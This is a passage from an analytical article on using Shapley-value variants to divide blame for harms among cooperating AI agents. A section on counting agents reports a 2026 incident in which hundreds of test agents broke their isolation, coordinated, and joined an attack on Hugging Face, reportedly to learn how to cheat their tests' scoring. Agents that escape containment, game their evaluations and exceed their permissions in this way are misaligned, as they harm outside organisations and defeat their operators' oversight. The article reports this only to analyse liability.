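and the second's is the same with the indices swapped. Mu and Najib argue that a vehicle that could certainly have stopped should bear more, and the formula agrees. With perfect brakes on the second vehicle ($f_2=0$), the shares would be 0.4 and 0.6.

A drawback of the formula is that a manufacturer could reduce its share by fitting worse brakes. If the second vehicle's brakes never worked on snow ($f_2=1$), its share would be 0 and the first vehicle's would be 0.8. This happens because the harm function includes only the decision at the junction. If it also included the options of approaching more slowly or staying at home, the second vehicle's best policy would be different and its share would no longer be 0. Choosing which strategies to count as available is therefore as much a normative decision as choosing a safe action.

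Mu and Najib's measure depends on the agents' strategies, not on the outcome. If both vehicles brake and still crash, $v$ is 0.12 for every coalition, so neither vehicle receives any blame.

They also claim that an agent's share cannot fall when the outcome under investigation becomes more inclusive, provided the agents could have avoided it, but this is not true in general. Suppose both purchasing agents are at fault. For the outcome "the company pays for a wrong order", both faults are necessary and each agent gets half the blame. The outcome "A places a wrong order" is more inclusive, but B has no influence on it, so B's share falls to zero and A gets all the blame. The proof assumes that raising some values of $v$ never lowers anyone's share. But between the first two rows of the table, B's share drops from 40 to 20 when $v(\{A\})$ rises from 20 to 60 and no other value changes.

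### Adding faults and repairing them

In the purchasing example, repairing the faults one at a time gave the same 60 and 40 as adding them. The same is true of every harm function. Define

$$v^*(S)=v(N)-v(N\setminus S).$$

$v^*(S)$ is the harm that the group would have avoided if the agents in $S$ had been at their baselines and everyone else had acted as they actually did. Game theorists call $v^*$ the dual of $v$. In the purchasing example, the but-for amounts are $v^*(\{A\})=100$ and $v^*(\{B\})=80$.

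To compare the shares in the two games, take an agent $i$ and a coalition $S$ without it, and let $T$ be the set of agents that are neither in $S$ nor equal to $i$. The contribution of $i$ to $S$ in the dual game is

$$v^*(S\cup\{i\})-v^*(S)=v(N\setminus S)-v(N\setminus(S\cup\{i\}))=v(T\cup\{i\})-v(T),$$

which is its contribution to $T$ in the original game. As $S$ runs through all the coalitions without $i$, so does $T$. The weights also match. Since $|S|=n-|T|-1$,

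$$\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}=\frac{(n-|T|-1)!\,|T|!}{n!}.$$

The two sums therefore have the same terms in a different order, and $\varphi_i(v^*)=\varphi_i(v)$ for every agent. This property is *self-duality*.

In a committee, the original game describes which groups can pass a proposal, and the dual describes which groups can block one. A self-dual measure of power is the same for both (Abe 2026, *Self-Duality and Transfer in Voting Games*). For a harm, the corresponding groups are those that could cause it and those that could prevent it. The paper also proves that self-duality can replace part of the transfer axiom, which voting theorists use in place of additivity. *Game theoretic foundations of the Gately power measure for directed networks* (2023) contains another dual pair, in which one game counts the nodes with at least one predecessor in a group and the other counts the nodes whose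 predecessors all belong to it. The two games have equal Shapley values, just as the shares were equal in the earlier cases where either fault sufficed and where the loss required both.

Not every rule is self-dual. For example, a rule that always counts A before B assigns 20 to A and 80 to B when we add the faults, but 100 to A and 0 to B when we repair them. The vendors would then have to argue about which direction to use.

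Self-duality connects two models that look quite different. Triantafyllou and colleagues, in their 2021 model, start from what the agents actually did and measure how much better a group could have done by switching to its best policy while the others stayed as they were. Mu and Najib start from a group's actual behaviour and let everyone else minimise the harm. If we write the first quantity as a reduction in harm, it is

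$$v(N)-\min_{\pi_S}\mathbb{E}\bigl[H(\pi_S,\,x_{N\setminus S})\bigr]=v(N)-v(N\setminus S)=v^*(S).$$

The two games are duals, so their Shapley shares are equal. For the vehicles, the first could have reduced the crash probability by $1-0.2=0.8$ on its own, the second by $1-0.6=0.4$, and both together by 0.88. The shares are

$$\tfrac12(0.8)+\tfrac12(0.88-0.4)=0.64,\qquad \tfrac12(0.4)+\tfrac12(0.88-0.8)=0.24,$$

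exactly as before. This requires the same measure of harm and the same allowed strategies in both models. If one model let the vehicles slow down before the junction and the other didn't, the shares could differ.

### When the other agents react

An investigator can make the agents in a coalition "act as they actually did" by fixing their recorded actions, or by fixing their policies and letting them respond to the new circumstances. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) gives an example where this choice matters. A bodyguard can put an antidote into the victim's water or wine. An assassin watches and then poisons the other drink. The bodyguard chooses the water, the assassin poisons the wine, and the victim dies.

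Suppose the bodyguard's baseline is to put the antidote into the wine and the assassin's is to do nothing. If we fix the assassin's recorded action, the bodyguard's baseline saves the victim, because the antidote goes into the poisoned wine. The death then requires both players' actions, so each gets half the blame. If we fix the assassin's policy instead, he sees the antidote go into the wine and poisons the water. The bodyguard never makes a difference, so he gets 0 and the assassin gets 1.

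The paper is about causes and does not compute these shares, but it similarly concludes that the bodyguard had no control over the outcome. This favours holding policies fixed. It also suggests caution about replaying the other agents' logged messages instead of running the agents again, which is a convenient shortcut in software. In simulations with a card game, Triantafyllou and colleagues found that correcting standard definitions of causation to address problems of this kind changed the agents' degrees of responsibility by a total of up to 50 to 112 percent, depending on the attribution method. Those methods did not include the Shapley value, so the figures indicate only that the effect can be large.

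In another of their examples, an assassin has two opportunities to poison a glass of water and uses the second only if he didn't use the first. Replacing his first action alone would not have saved the victim, since he would have poisoned the water later. An AI agent that retries a failed command behaves the same way. If the players are agents, the baseline has to replace everything an agent did in the incident, not just the step that went wrong.

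When policies are held fixed, agents can still react to a changed action, which raises the question of who should be credited with the effect of those reactions. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, simulated a clinician and an AI assistant who together treat a patient with sepsis. The treatment failed, but they estimated an 82 percent chance that it would have succeeded if the clinician had overridden the assistant at one step and given a different treatment. They estimated that 45.6 percent of this effect came through the later decisions of the clinician and the assistant, and 54.4 percent through the patient's condition. They then used the Shapley value to divide the part that came through later decisions between the two decision-makers. Crediting the override with the whole 82 percent would overlook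 that nearly half of the benefit depended on good decisions afterwards.

### When the task cannot start

Removing an agent can leave the others with nothing to do. In a pipeline, an agent that pays invoices has no input if the agent that places orders is missing. *Game Representations and Extensions of the Shapley Value* (2024) states that the Shapley formula is undefined if some coalitions cannot form, because it uses a value for every coalition.

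One could set the harm to 0 whenever a missing agent stops the task. Suppose a messenger agent forwards A's orders to B unchanged. Without the messenger, B never sees the wrong order, so the company loses nothing. It also loses nothing without A or B (ignoring any shortage). The loss requires all three agents, so the Shapley value assigns 33.3 to each, including the messenger, which made no mistake. The null player axiom doesn't exempt the messenger, because removing it changes the harm. In a pipeline of ten agents where one made a mistake, the same convention would assign a tenth of the loss to each.

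With a safe-action baseline, the messenger would have forwarded the order correctly, as it actually did, so it is a null player and gets 0. Every coalition can also form, because an agent outside the coalition still passes its baseline output to the next agent. Removal is therefore a poor default for pipelines, although it is the easiest baseline to program. It measures how much the harm depended on an agent's presence, and a faultless agent can be as necessary as a careless one. Removal can still be used if the impossible coalitions or joining orders are excluded, but this requires a different formula.

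A related problem arises when the task starts but puts the agents in an unfamiliar situation. If removing A leaves B with a blank order form, B might reject it, ask a person for help, or invent an order. The resulting loss reflects how B handles blank forms, which may never occur in normal operation. Small corrections, such as the minimal edits in *CausalFlow*, are less likely to cause this problem than deletions. But even a correct order can later put the other agents in situations nobody designed or tested them for, and the further the rerun departs from the recorded run, the less reason there is to trust its result.

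### When repeated runs differ

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a rerun can end differently even if nothing was changed. *ReplayRCA* (2026) cites an experiment in which reruns without guidance repaired 6.9 percent of failures. It measures repair as the difference between the success rates of two sets of continuations, so that lucky reruns don't count. The rule in *CausalFlow* offers less protection because it requires only one success among several corrections. If correcting an irrelevant step had a 6.9 percent chance of coinciding with a lucky rerun, five such corrections would produce at least one success about 30 percent of the time.

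Averaging over many reruns removes this noise, but it also means dividing the average loss instead of the actual loss. Suppose B's policy is to check half of its orders, and it happened not to check on the day the company lost 100. If we keep A's wrong order and rerun B's policy, the average loss is 60. With careful checking as B's baseline, A's share is 40 and B's is 20, which leaves 40 of the actual loss unassigned. Averaging may still be the right way to evaluate B's policy.

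To divide the actual loss, we would have to keep the luck of that day fixed and change only the agents' behaviour. Triantafyllou and colleagues point out that the probabilities alone don't determine what would then have happened. Suppose B checks half of its orders whether A's message is formal or casual, and a random number decides each case. Low numbers might lead to a check for both kinds of message, or low numbers might lead to a check for formal messages and high numbers for casual ones. Both mechanisms produce the same frequencies, so no number of reruns can distinguish them. But if a formal message went unchecked, a casual one would also have gone unchecked under the first mechanism, whereas B would have checked it under the second.

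Triantafyllou and colleagues deal with this by assuming a class of models that excludes some counterintuitive answers, but that assumption can't be tested on the same data. For software, one could in principle record the random numbers and reuse them. This would single out one mechanism, but the shares would then depend on how the program converts random numbers into words, and it is hard to see why that should change what a vendor pays.

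### Reading the shares from the record

Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, see these difficulties as a reason to avoid altered reruns altogether. They argue that a list of participating agents does not determine an outcome, because the same agents can have different effects depending on the order they act in and who uses their output. Reruns also require many model calls, and each change can alter everything after it. They propose to read each agent's contribution from the transcript of the actual run.

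Their method begins with the parts of the final output scored by a rubric (a list of weighted criteria). A language model traces each part back through the transcript, noting which earlier content it came from and which agent performed each step. They call the resulting network of content and links a semantic generation hypergraph. The method uses this network to find the smallest groups of agents whose steps were enough to produce each scored part. A coalition's value is the total weight of the parts that its members' steps were enough to produce, and the method applies the ordinary Shapley rule to these values to calculate each agent's share.

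In their medical example, one agent extracts the patient's details and symptoms from a dialogue. A second uses them to make a diagnosis and set a dose limit, a third jumps straight from the dialogue to the same diagnosis, and a fourth writes the prescription. The diagnosis has a weight of 10. The first two agents together suffice for it, and so does the third alone, which gives the function

$$10\,u_{\{1,2\}}+10\,u_{\{3\}}-10\,u_{\{1,2,3\}}$$

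and shares of 1.67, 1.67 and 6.67. The prescription has a weight of 20 and requires the first, second and fourth agents, who get 6.67 each. In total the first two agents get 8.33 each and the others 6.67 each, and the method needed only one run to find this.

The method misses facts about what would have happened otherwise, as the purchasing example shows. The transcript contains a wrong order and a payment, and the loss required both, so the method would presumably assign 50 to each agent. A's error would have cost 20 even if B had been careful, but the transcript doesn't show this because nobody cancelled the order. For the same reason, a record of the poisoning would omit the assassin's willingness to switch glasses. Anyone who thinks such facts matter to responsibility needs counterfactuals even with a complete transcript.

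Jiang and colleagues prove that their shares equal the ordinary Shapley shares under certain conditions. Whether an output part appears must depend only on which agents take part, the transcript must show everything relevant, and no content may mask other content or depend on the order of the steps. These conditions exclude most of the hard cases above, so the theorem connects the method to the Shapley value where altered reruns are least problematic and doesn't cover the workflows that motivated the method.

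The method also relies partly on counterfactuals. According to the paper, one possible criterion for a link is that the later content would be substantially less likely without the earlier content. A language model judges this by reading, and the researchers tested its judgements by rerunning single agents. For 160 links, the later content appeared in 95.8 percent of reruns with the original context and in 2.1 percent after they deleted the supporting content. As a control, they reworded the context without changing its meaning, and the later content appeared in 96.0 percent of reruns. The test confirmed 149 of the 160 links. Anyone who uses altered reruns could adopt this control, since it separates the effect of the missing content from the effect of the editing. The results also suggest that short reruns can be fairly stable, although the test covered only one agent at a time and one model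 at its least random setting.

Jiang and colleagues compared their shares with ordinary Shapley shares on 50 medical questions, using three agents that worked independently so that the conditions of the theorem held. The two rankings of the agents had a correlation of 0.814 (1 is perfect agreement), and their method needed one seventh as many model calls as the ordinary Shapley calculation. The correlation with the Shapley ranking was 0.575 when agents were ranked by leaving out one at a time, and 0.479 when a language model judged the contributions directly. With four agents, the correlation for Jiang and colleagues' method dropped to 0.665.

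The ordinary Shapley shares in this comparison were not entirely reliable either. A language model scored each coalition's answer, and its verdicts on the same answer sometimes differed even at a temperature of zero, which is supposed to remove randomness. In a sample of 206 rubric items scored three times each, the verdicts split two to one on 5.3 percent of the items for the full group and on 22.3 percent for at least one coalition. The researchers excluded such items from the main comparison, but an investigator of a real incident could not exclude the part of the harm that the model scored inconsistently.

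The most worrying errors for blame involve penalties. One rubric item deducted 9 points because the answer did not clearly oppose an unproven treatment. None of the three agents had opposed it, so each should have lost 3 points, but the method assigned all 9 to the one agent that had discussed the evidence and called the treatment a last resort. Another item required unconditional advice to seek medical attention, and the method treated two agents as having met this requirement although neither had given such advice. Both mistakes involve omissions, which leave no text to trace. Many harms also involve omissions, including B's failure to check the order.

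The choice of language model that reads the transcript also affects the result. Jiang and colleagues repeated the analysis of 200 workflows with four other models, and the agents' rankings correlated with the original ones at 0.816 to 0.959. The sizes of the shares varied more, and the researchers claim stability only for the rankings. A ranking may be enough to decide which agent to improve first, but vendors dividing a loss need to know the size of each share.

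In a further test, the researchers planted false content in the agents' outputs and measured how far the final score dropped. For medium and strong interference, the ranking of agents by share and the ranking by damage had an average correlation of 0.868. The exceptions include agents that contributed little content to a normal run but could make the whole workflow fail when corrupted. A small share seems right as credit for such an agent when the work goes well, but it would be a poor guide to the agent's part in a failure.

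## Order of action, delegation and copies of one model

The Shapley formula averages over every order in which the agents could be added and treats each agent as separate from the rest. These assumptions often suit groups of AI agents poorly. One agent may have to wait for another's output, two agents may be able to communicate only through a third, and one company may run the same model hundreds of times. Game theorists have adapted the formula to each of these situations, and the adapted versions can assign quite different shares of blame for the same harm.

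### When one agent acts after another

In the purchasing example, A places its order before B pays, so one might object to the orders in which B comes first. Faigle and Kern (1992), in *The Shapley value for cooperative games under precedence constraints*, defined a value that averages marginal contributions only over the orders that respect a given precedence among the players. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, use a more general rule, which gives each order $\pi$ a weight $w(\pi)$:

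$$\varphi_i^{w}(v)=\sum_{\pi}w(\pi)\,\bigl[v(P_i^{\pi}\cup\{i\})-v(P_i^{\pi})\bigr].$$

Here $P_i^{\pi}$ is the set of agents before $i$ in the order $\pi$, and the weights add up to 1. Equal weights give the ordinary Shapley value. With any other weights, the value still satisfies efficiency, additivity and the null player axiom, but not symmetry.

A rule that counts only the order A, B is not self-dual. When we add the faults in that order, A gets 20 and B gets 80, but when we repair them in that order, A gets 100 and B gets 0. Adding and repairing also give conflicting results when the loss requires both faults and when either fault alone is enough to cause it.

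| Case | Adding faults, A first | Repairing faults, A first | All orders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The loss requires both faults | A 0, B 100 | A 100, B 0 | A 50, B 50 |
| Either fault suffices | A 100, B 0 | A 0, B 100 | A 50, B 50 |
| Purchasing example | A 20, B 80 | A 100, B 0 | A 60, B 40 |

Both directions can be defended. When B's turn came, the wrong order already existed, and B could still affect only the difference of 80 between cancelling it and paying for it. That supports adding the faults. But A's vendor has to admit that a correct order would have prevented all of the harm, which supports repairing them. A acted first in both arguments, so the order of events can't decide between them. The sequential liability games of tort law, in which one wrongdoing follows another, raise the same difficulty.

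Frye and colleagues let the user choose whether causes come before their effects, which they call the distal approach, or after them, the proximate approach. They wanted to explain predictions rather than divide harms, and one of their tests used a neural network that predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. The person's sex had a fairly small Shapley value, but it had the largest value of any feature when age, sex, native country and race had to come before features such as education and marital status. Coming first raised its value because sex already carries part of the information in the later features, much as one fire already does the damage of the other. In the purchasing example, however, the faults depend on each other, so coming first lowers A's share from 60 to 20.

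With a safe-action baseline, every coalition can form, even though B acts later. The workflow therefore does not require leaving out the orders that start with B, and doing so is a further judgement about responsibility.

Removing agents does make some coalitions impossible, but restricting the orders works badly there too. In the pipeline where a messenger forwards A's order to B, the loss appears only once B, the last agent, is added, so B bears all 100. The restriction reduces the faultless messenger's share from 33.3 under the ordinary rule to zero, but it also leaves A with no share.

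Algaba and van den Brink (2019), in *The Shapley Value and Games with Hierarchies*, report another weakness of Faigle and Kern's value, which is that irrelevant players can change everyone else's shares. Suppose agents X and Y together cause a loss of 100 and neither has to wait for the other, so each gets 50. X's vendor now attaches a logging agent L that runs after X and affects nothing. Three orders respect the precedence:

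- X, Y, L, in which Y completes the harm
- X, L, Y, in which Y completes the harm
- Y, X, L, in which X completes the harm

X's share falls to 33.3 and Y's rises to 66.7. With ten such loggers, X's share would be 8.3. Under the ordinary rule, adding a null player doesn't change the other players' shares. Algaba and van den Brink also describe a corrected value that ignores irrelevant players. A court that wanted to restrict the orders would need a similar correction.

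### When an orchestrator links the others

Suppose an orchestrator O hands out subtasks to two sub-agents, B and C, and collects the results. B gives a fraudulent supplier access to an account, and C raises the account's spending limit. Together these acts cost the company 90, but either alone would have cost nothing. If O made no mistake, the harm function is $90\,u_{\{B,C\}}$, and the shares are 45 for B, 45 for C and 0 for O.

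B and C can communicate only through O, however. Myerson proposed in 1977 that a coalition whose members cannot all reach one another should count only for what its connected parts can do separately, as *Game-theoretic Network Centrality* (2018) explains. If $G$ is the network of links and $S/G$ is the list of connected parts of $S$, the new harm function is

$$v_G(S)=\sum_{K\in S/G}v(K).$$

The Myerson value is the Shapley value of $v_G$. Without O, the coalition of B and C splits into two single agents, neither of which causes harm. Only the full group causes the harm of 90, so each of the three agents gets 30.

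Myerson's axioms lead to the same numbers. One requires the shares in each connected part to add up to the harm of that part, and the other requires a new link to change the shares of the two agents it joins by the same amount. With only the link between O and B, there is no harm, so every share is 0. Adding the link between O and C must then give O and C equal shares. Adding the links in the opposite order gives O and B equal shares, so all three shares are equal.

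The orchestrator's share doesn't necessarily shrink as the group grows. *Linguistic Indirectness in Public Cheap-Talk Games* contains formulas for a star network, in which every agent is linked only to a hub.

The formulas in this 2025 paper assign the hub a third of whatever the connections between the outer agents produce, however many outer agents there are. If every pair among ten sub-agents caused a separate loss through O, O would bear 33.3 percent of the total and each sub-agent 6.7 percent. If a single loss required all ten and O, each of the eleven agents would bear one eleventh.

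Whether O should carry a third depends on what a careful orchestrator would have done. If it would have noticed that the two requests were dangerous together, O was also at fault, and the harm function should include that fault. The ordinary rule then already gives O its 30. If a careful orchestrator would have passed on the same requests, the 30 reflects only O's position, as the messenger's 33.3 did. The Myerson value can't distinguish these cases, because the network is the same in both. Its axiom about new links also suits human negotiators better than software. Two traders can each refuse to deal with the other, so it seems fair for both to gain equally from a link, but a sub-agent usually can't refuse its orchestrator.

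A different rule treats the orchestrator as a superior whose permission the sub-agents need. Algaba and van den Brink define the permission value as the Shapley value of a game in which an agent counts only if all its superiors are also in the coalition. In a monotone game, a superior gets at least as much as any agent directly under it. Faigle and Kern's value reverses this requirement, so a superior can join only after its subordinates. According to the review of *The Shapley value for cooperative games under precedence constraints*, these interpretations are complementary and the resulting solutions are fundamentally different. The table compares the rules for the joint loss of 90 and for a loss of 90 that B causes alone.

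| Rule | B and C cause 90 together | B causes 90 alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shapley value | O 0, B 45, C 45 | O 0, B 90, C 0 |
| Faigle and Kern's value, sub-agents first | O 0, B 45, C 45 | O 0, B 90, C 0 |
| Myerson value | O 30, B 30, C 30 | O 0, B 90, C 0 |
| Permission value | O 30, B 30, C 30 | O 45, B 45, C 0 |

The permission value assigns O half the blame for what B did alone. This seems reasonable if O reviewed and approved the act, but harsh if O gave a sensible instruction that B ignored.

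Experiments also suggest that an orchestrator's large share can result from how it is measured. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agents that Matter*, computed Shapley values for the contributions of language-model agents to success at a planning task. In teams with an orchestrator at the centre, the evenness of these values, where 1 means perfectly even, was 0.580 when they removed agents and 0.929 when they kept every role but put a different model behind it. Removing an orchestrator can stop the whole team, whereas replacing its model shows how much depends on how it does its job. The second comparison is closer to what a court would want to know. Across their tests, the Shapley, Myerson and Owen values mostly ranked the agents alike, with average correlations between 0.76 and 1.0, but the sizes of the values differed. The choice among these rules may therefore matter more for dividing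 damages than for finding the most important agent.

### When one agent becomes several

B's vendor could run two copies of B instead of one. How this affects the shares depends on how the copies work together. Suppose first that both copies check every order and either can stop the payment. The loss of 100 then requires both to fail, and the harm function is

$$v=20\,u_{\{A\}}+80\,u_{\{A,B_1,B_2\}}.$$

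The three agents divide the 80 equally, so B's side carries 53.3 instead of 40. Now suppose that either copy can approve a payment by itself and both approve this one. One failure is enough, and the harm function becomes

$$v=20\,u_{\{A\}}+80\,u_{\{A,B_1\}}+80\,u_{\{A,B_2\}}-80\,u_{\{A,B_1,B_2\}}.$$

Each copy gets $40-26.7=13.3$, so B's side carries 26.7 and A carries 73.3. With $k$ copies, B's side carries $80k/(k+1)$ if all must fail and $80/(k+1)$ if one failure is enough. For nine copies, these shares are 72 and 8 respectively.

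The number of copies affects how often losses happen, as well as the shares that apply after a loss. The vendor's share looks perverse on its own, because it rises when the vendor adds a second check, which is a precaution, and falls when any of nine copies can approve a payment, which is reckless. Suppose A has made its mistake and each copy misses it with probability $q$. With one copy, B's vendor pays $40q$ on average. With two copies that must both fail, and that fail independently, it pays $53.3q^2$ on average. This is less whenever $q$ is below 0.75, so the vendor still gains from the second check unless its checkers are very poor.

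Copies of one model may not fail independently, because they have the same weaknesses. If two copies always miss the same errors, the second check prevents nothing, and the vendor's average cost rises to $53.3q$. If either can approve alone, the cost falls to $26.7q$, although the company is no safer than with one copy. An operator who chooses the number of identical agents can therefore reduce its payments without reducing the harm.

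The Banzhaf index doesn't have this problem. It gives B's side 40 in both designs because it satisfies 2-efficiency, but the amounts for all agents add up to 80 in one design and 120 in the other. Owen's 1977 value keeps the total at 100. *Fast Algorithms for Game-Theoretic Centrality Measures* (2015) presents it as a division in two steps, first among groups of players and then inside each group. If A is one group and the copies of B are another, the first step is the same as the original purchasing example, so the groups get 60 and 40. The copies then get 20 each, because they are interchangeable.

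Another way to compute Owen's value is to average over only the orders that keep each group's members together. For the two copies, these orders are A, B₁, B₂; A, B₂, B₁; B₁, B₂, A; and B₂, B₁, A. A contributes 20 in half of them and 100 in the other half, whichever way the copies work together. Adding more copies to the group doesn't change this.

Owen's value can be unfair because it can assign different shares of blame to interchangeable agents in different groups. *Highly mutually dependent unions and new axiomatizations of the Owen value* (2025) lists two symmetry conditions, one for players within a group and one for whole groups, but neither requires equal shares for such agents. Suppose a loss of 90 occurs only if three interchangeable agents are all at fault, and two of them belong to one vendor. The ordinary Shapley value gives each agent 30, while Owen's value gives 45 to the agent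 on its own and 22.5 to each of the others. The vendor of the single agent could fairly object that its agent did nothing worse than the other two.

The vendors will also disagree about how to group the copies. B's vendor would want its copies to count as one player when all of them had to fail, and as many players when one copy's failure was enough. A's vendor would want the reverse. Somebody therefore has to decide the groupings before anyone knows how a particular loss happened.

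### Runs, models or companies

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, illustrate how hard it is to say what counts as one agent. In their story, an assistant asked to improve a home internet connection starts seventeen copies of itself and consults several other systems, and somewhere in the process the group gains unauthorised access to a defence contractor's network. The assistant and its copies might be one agent or eighteen. Arbel and colleagues distinguish two legal tasks. *Thin* identification connects each action to a human principal, and *thick* identification sorts the AI systems themselves into lasting units with coherent goals. The law needs thin identification to make people pay, and thick identification if penalties are to influence the systems directly.

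The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is a real case of this kind. OpenAI had started cybersecurity tests with tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from each other. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of these joined the attack. According to Greenblatt, they joined mostly to learn how their tests' automatic scoring worked so that they could cheat it. Each agent was a separate run of a model on one task. The players could be the 700 runs, the models behind them, or OpenAI.

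If the runs are the players, we can infer little about their shares from the facts that are easy to count. Greenblatt estimates that one run sent about 10 percent of all assignments during its active periods, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen runs had received work that traced back to it. But many runs were already pursuing the same projects before it began to coordinate them, and they might have done almost as much without it. In that case, its contribution to the full group was small, even if it would have been larger in a smaller group. The run that set up the main message board is in a similar position, because another run had set up a different board about five hours earlier.

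The Myerson value would require a map of which runs could communicate with each other. OpenAI's intended map had no links, and under it each run would be blamed only for the harm it could have done alone. The map would therefore have to show the links the runs actually made, including those nobody authorised.

Some evidence supports treating the runs as a single agent. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) describes runs that gave up their own chance of success to help the group, and quotes Andrew Hall, a researcher at Anthropic, who found this focus on the collective striking. The same article mentions a run that first tried to delay such a sacrifice and apparently had to be persuaded. This behavior fits a group of cooperating agents at least as well as one agent with one goal.

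Counting models instead gives a much shorter list. An internal OpenAI model was the main one involved, and Greenblatt's evidence suggests that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5 percent of the activity. That percentage isn't a causal share either. GPT-5.6 Sol may have added almost nothing if the other model's runs would have carried out the attack anyway, or a lot if it supplied a step that those runs could not. Rerunning the tests with a different model in place of GPT-5.6 Sol could show how much it added. The result would help OpenAI decide which model to retrain, but it wouldn't change what OpenAI owes to outsiders.

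For liability, OpenAI is a more sensible player than the individual runs. It can pay, and it made decisions that no run made. In TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach*, Ben Bernstein of the security firm Huntress says that researchers essentially triggered the incident by assigning roughly 200 impossible tasks. If only the runs are players, those tasks are part of the fixed circumstances, and the choice to assign them gets no share of the blame. If OpenAI is a player, its baseline can include solvable tasks, better isolation and closer monitoring.

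The number of players also matters when someone outside OpenAI may be partly responsible. The runs used credentials exposed on the public internet. Suppose, for illustration, that a third party was at fault for exposing them and that the attack depended on the exposure. If the attack also required all 700 runs, the ordinary Shapley value would assign the third party 1/701 of the harm, or 0.14 percent. If any single run would have been enough, the third party's share would be 700/701, or 99.86 percent. Counting OpenAI as one player, or grouping its runs under Owen's value, gives each side half in both cases.

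Grouping by company becomes harder when several companies run the same model, because Owen's value requires every player to belong to exactly one group. If two operators each run a copy of a third company's model, the copies can be grouped by operator, to reflect who deployed and supervised them, or by model, to reflect their shared flaw, but not both. One could keep the operators as separate players and add the model's developer as another, with a safer model as the developer's baseline.

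## Agents whose presence reduced the harm

In the examples so far, no agent made the outcome better than its baseline would have. But many AI systems include agents whose job is to catch other agents' mistakes, and the Shapley value can give such an agent a negative share of the harm.

Suppose a monitoring agent C takes the place of the logging agent D in the purchasing example. C watches the company's payments, and when both faults occur, it recovers 30 of the 100. It can't recover the fee for cancelling a wrong order. If C's baseline is to do nothing, the harm function is

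$$v(\{A\})=v(\{A,C\})=20,\quad v(\{A,B\})=100,\quad v(\{A,B,C\})=70,$$

and every other coalition has a value of 0. The company has lost 70.

| Order | A adds | B adds | C adds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, B, C | 20 | 80 | −30 |
| A, C, B | 20 | 50 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 100 | 0 | −30 |
| B, C, A | 70 | 0 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 20 | 50 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 70 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 50 | 30 | −10 |

### What a share of −10 means

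C saved the company 30, but its Shapley value is −10, the average of its contributions over the six orders in which the agents can be added. C contributes −30 in the two orders where both faults are already present when it is added, and 0 in the other four.

The shares have to add up to 70, so if C has −10, A and B must have 80 between them, which is more than the company lost. Without C they would have had 60 and 40. C's work has therefore reduced each of their shares by 10, and C gets credit only for the remaining 10. We can see why by writing the harm function as a sum of parts:

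$$v=20\,u_{\{A\}}+80\,u_{\{A,B\}}-30\,u_{\{A,B,C\}}.$$

As before, the members of each group share its coefficient equally. *Beyond Shapley Values* (2025) calls this coefficient a Harsanyi dividend. The recovery belongs to the group of all three agents, because C would have had nothing to recover without the two faults. A's vendor therefore gains 10 from the recovery, even though A contributed only a wrong order. This seems odd, and it happens because the harm function records only that the recovery required all three agents, not which of them did the recovering.

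If the vendors settled according to these shares, A's vendor would pay 50 and B's would pay 30. The company would receive 70 of the 80, and C's vendor would receive the other 10.

### When no share can be negative

An agent's share can be negative only if adding the agent to at least one coalition lowers the harm. This never happens in a monotone game, where $v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\ge 0$ for every coalition $S$ without $i$. The Shapley formula multiplies each difference by a positive weight and adds the results, so $\varphi_i(v)\ge 0$. *LandscapeSHAP* (2026) uses the same argument for a game whose players are features of a data set's shape. It also finds that these features can have negative shares in the output of a model trained on the data, because the model can give them negative coefficients. The sign of a share can therefore depend on what $v$ measures, even when the players are the same.

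Some models of responsibility are monotone because they measure what a group could have done. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (Baier, Funke and Majumdar, 2021) considers whether a coalition could have avoided the outcome by changing its strategy while everyone else kept to theirs. If it could, so could any larger coalition that contains it, because the extra members could have repeated what they did. Friedenberg and Halpern require group blame to be monotone for the same reason, and the group improvements that Triantafyllou and colleagues measure also can't shrink as a group grows. *Responsibility in Actor-Based Systems* (2024) defines its games as monotone, with coalition values of either 0 or 1, so every share lies between 0 and 1.

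The best-policy baseline, which also makes every game monotone, changes the result for C. If C could have recovered at most 30, it would also have recovered 30 at its baseline. The loss from both faults is then 70 whether or not C is in the coalition, so C is a null player. The harm function becomes $20\,u_{\{A\}}+50\,u_{\{A,B\}}$, which gives A 45, B 25 and C 0. If C could have recovered 50, the loss from both faults would be 50 with C at its best and 70 with C as it actually behaved. C would bear a third of the difference, or 6.67.

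The same recovery can therefore give C a share of −10, 0 or 6.67. The choice of baseline depends on what the company could expect of C. If the company paid for a monitor that recovers whatever it can, the best-policy baseline seems right, and C deserves no special credit for doing its job. If C had no duty to monitor payments, doing nothing is more natural. But a company deciding whether to keep C would want to know if C was useful, and a monotone game can't show that it was.

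### Keeping, removing or separating the negative share

If the harm function isn't monotone, an agent's share of the blame can be negative, and whoever allocates the blame has to decide how to treat that share. The table compares four ways of doing so in the purchasing example, with C's baseline set to doing nothing.

| Treatment | A | B | C | Sum | Axiom it violates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
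| Keep the signed shares | 50 | 30 | −10 | 70 | None |
| Set negative shares to zero | 50 | 30 | 0 | 80 | Efficiency, additivity |
| Set to zero and rescale | 43.75 | 26.25 | 0 | 70 | Additivity |
| Divide harm done and harm prevented separately | 60 | 40 | −30 | 70 | Symmetry |

Signed shares can be kept without any mathematical problem, because the Shapley value allows $v$ to take any real value and an agent's contributions to be negative (*Relation-Stratified Sampling for Shapley Values Estimation in Relational Databases*, 2025). They suit engineers who want to know which agents make a system better or worse. In *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?*, Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025) propose using them to train teams of language-model agents, but haven't yet tested this. Their $v$ measures team performance, so a negative share marks a harmful agent, whereas in a harm game it marks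 a helpful one. They want to keep the sign so that training penalises harmful behaviour instead of ignoring it.

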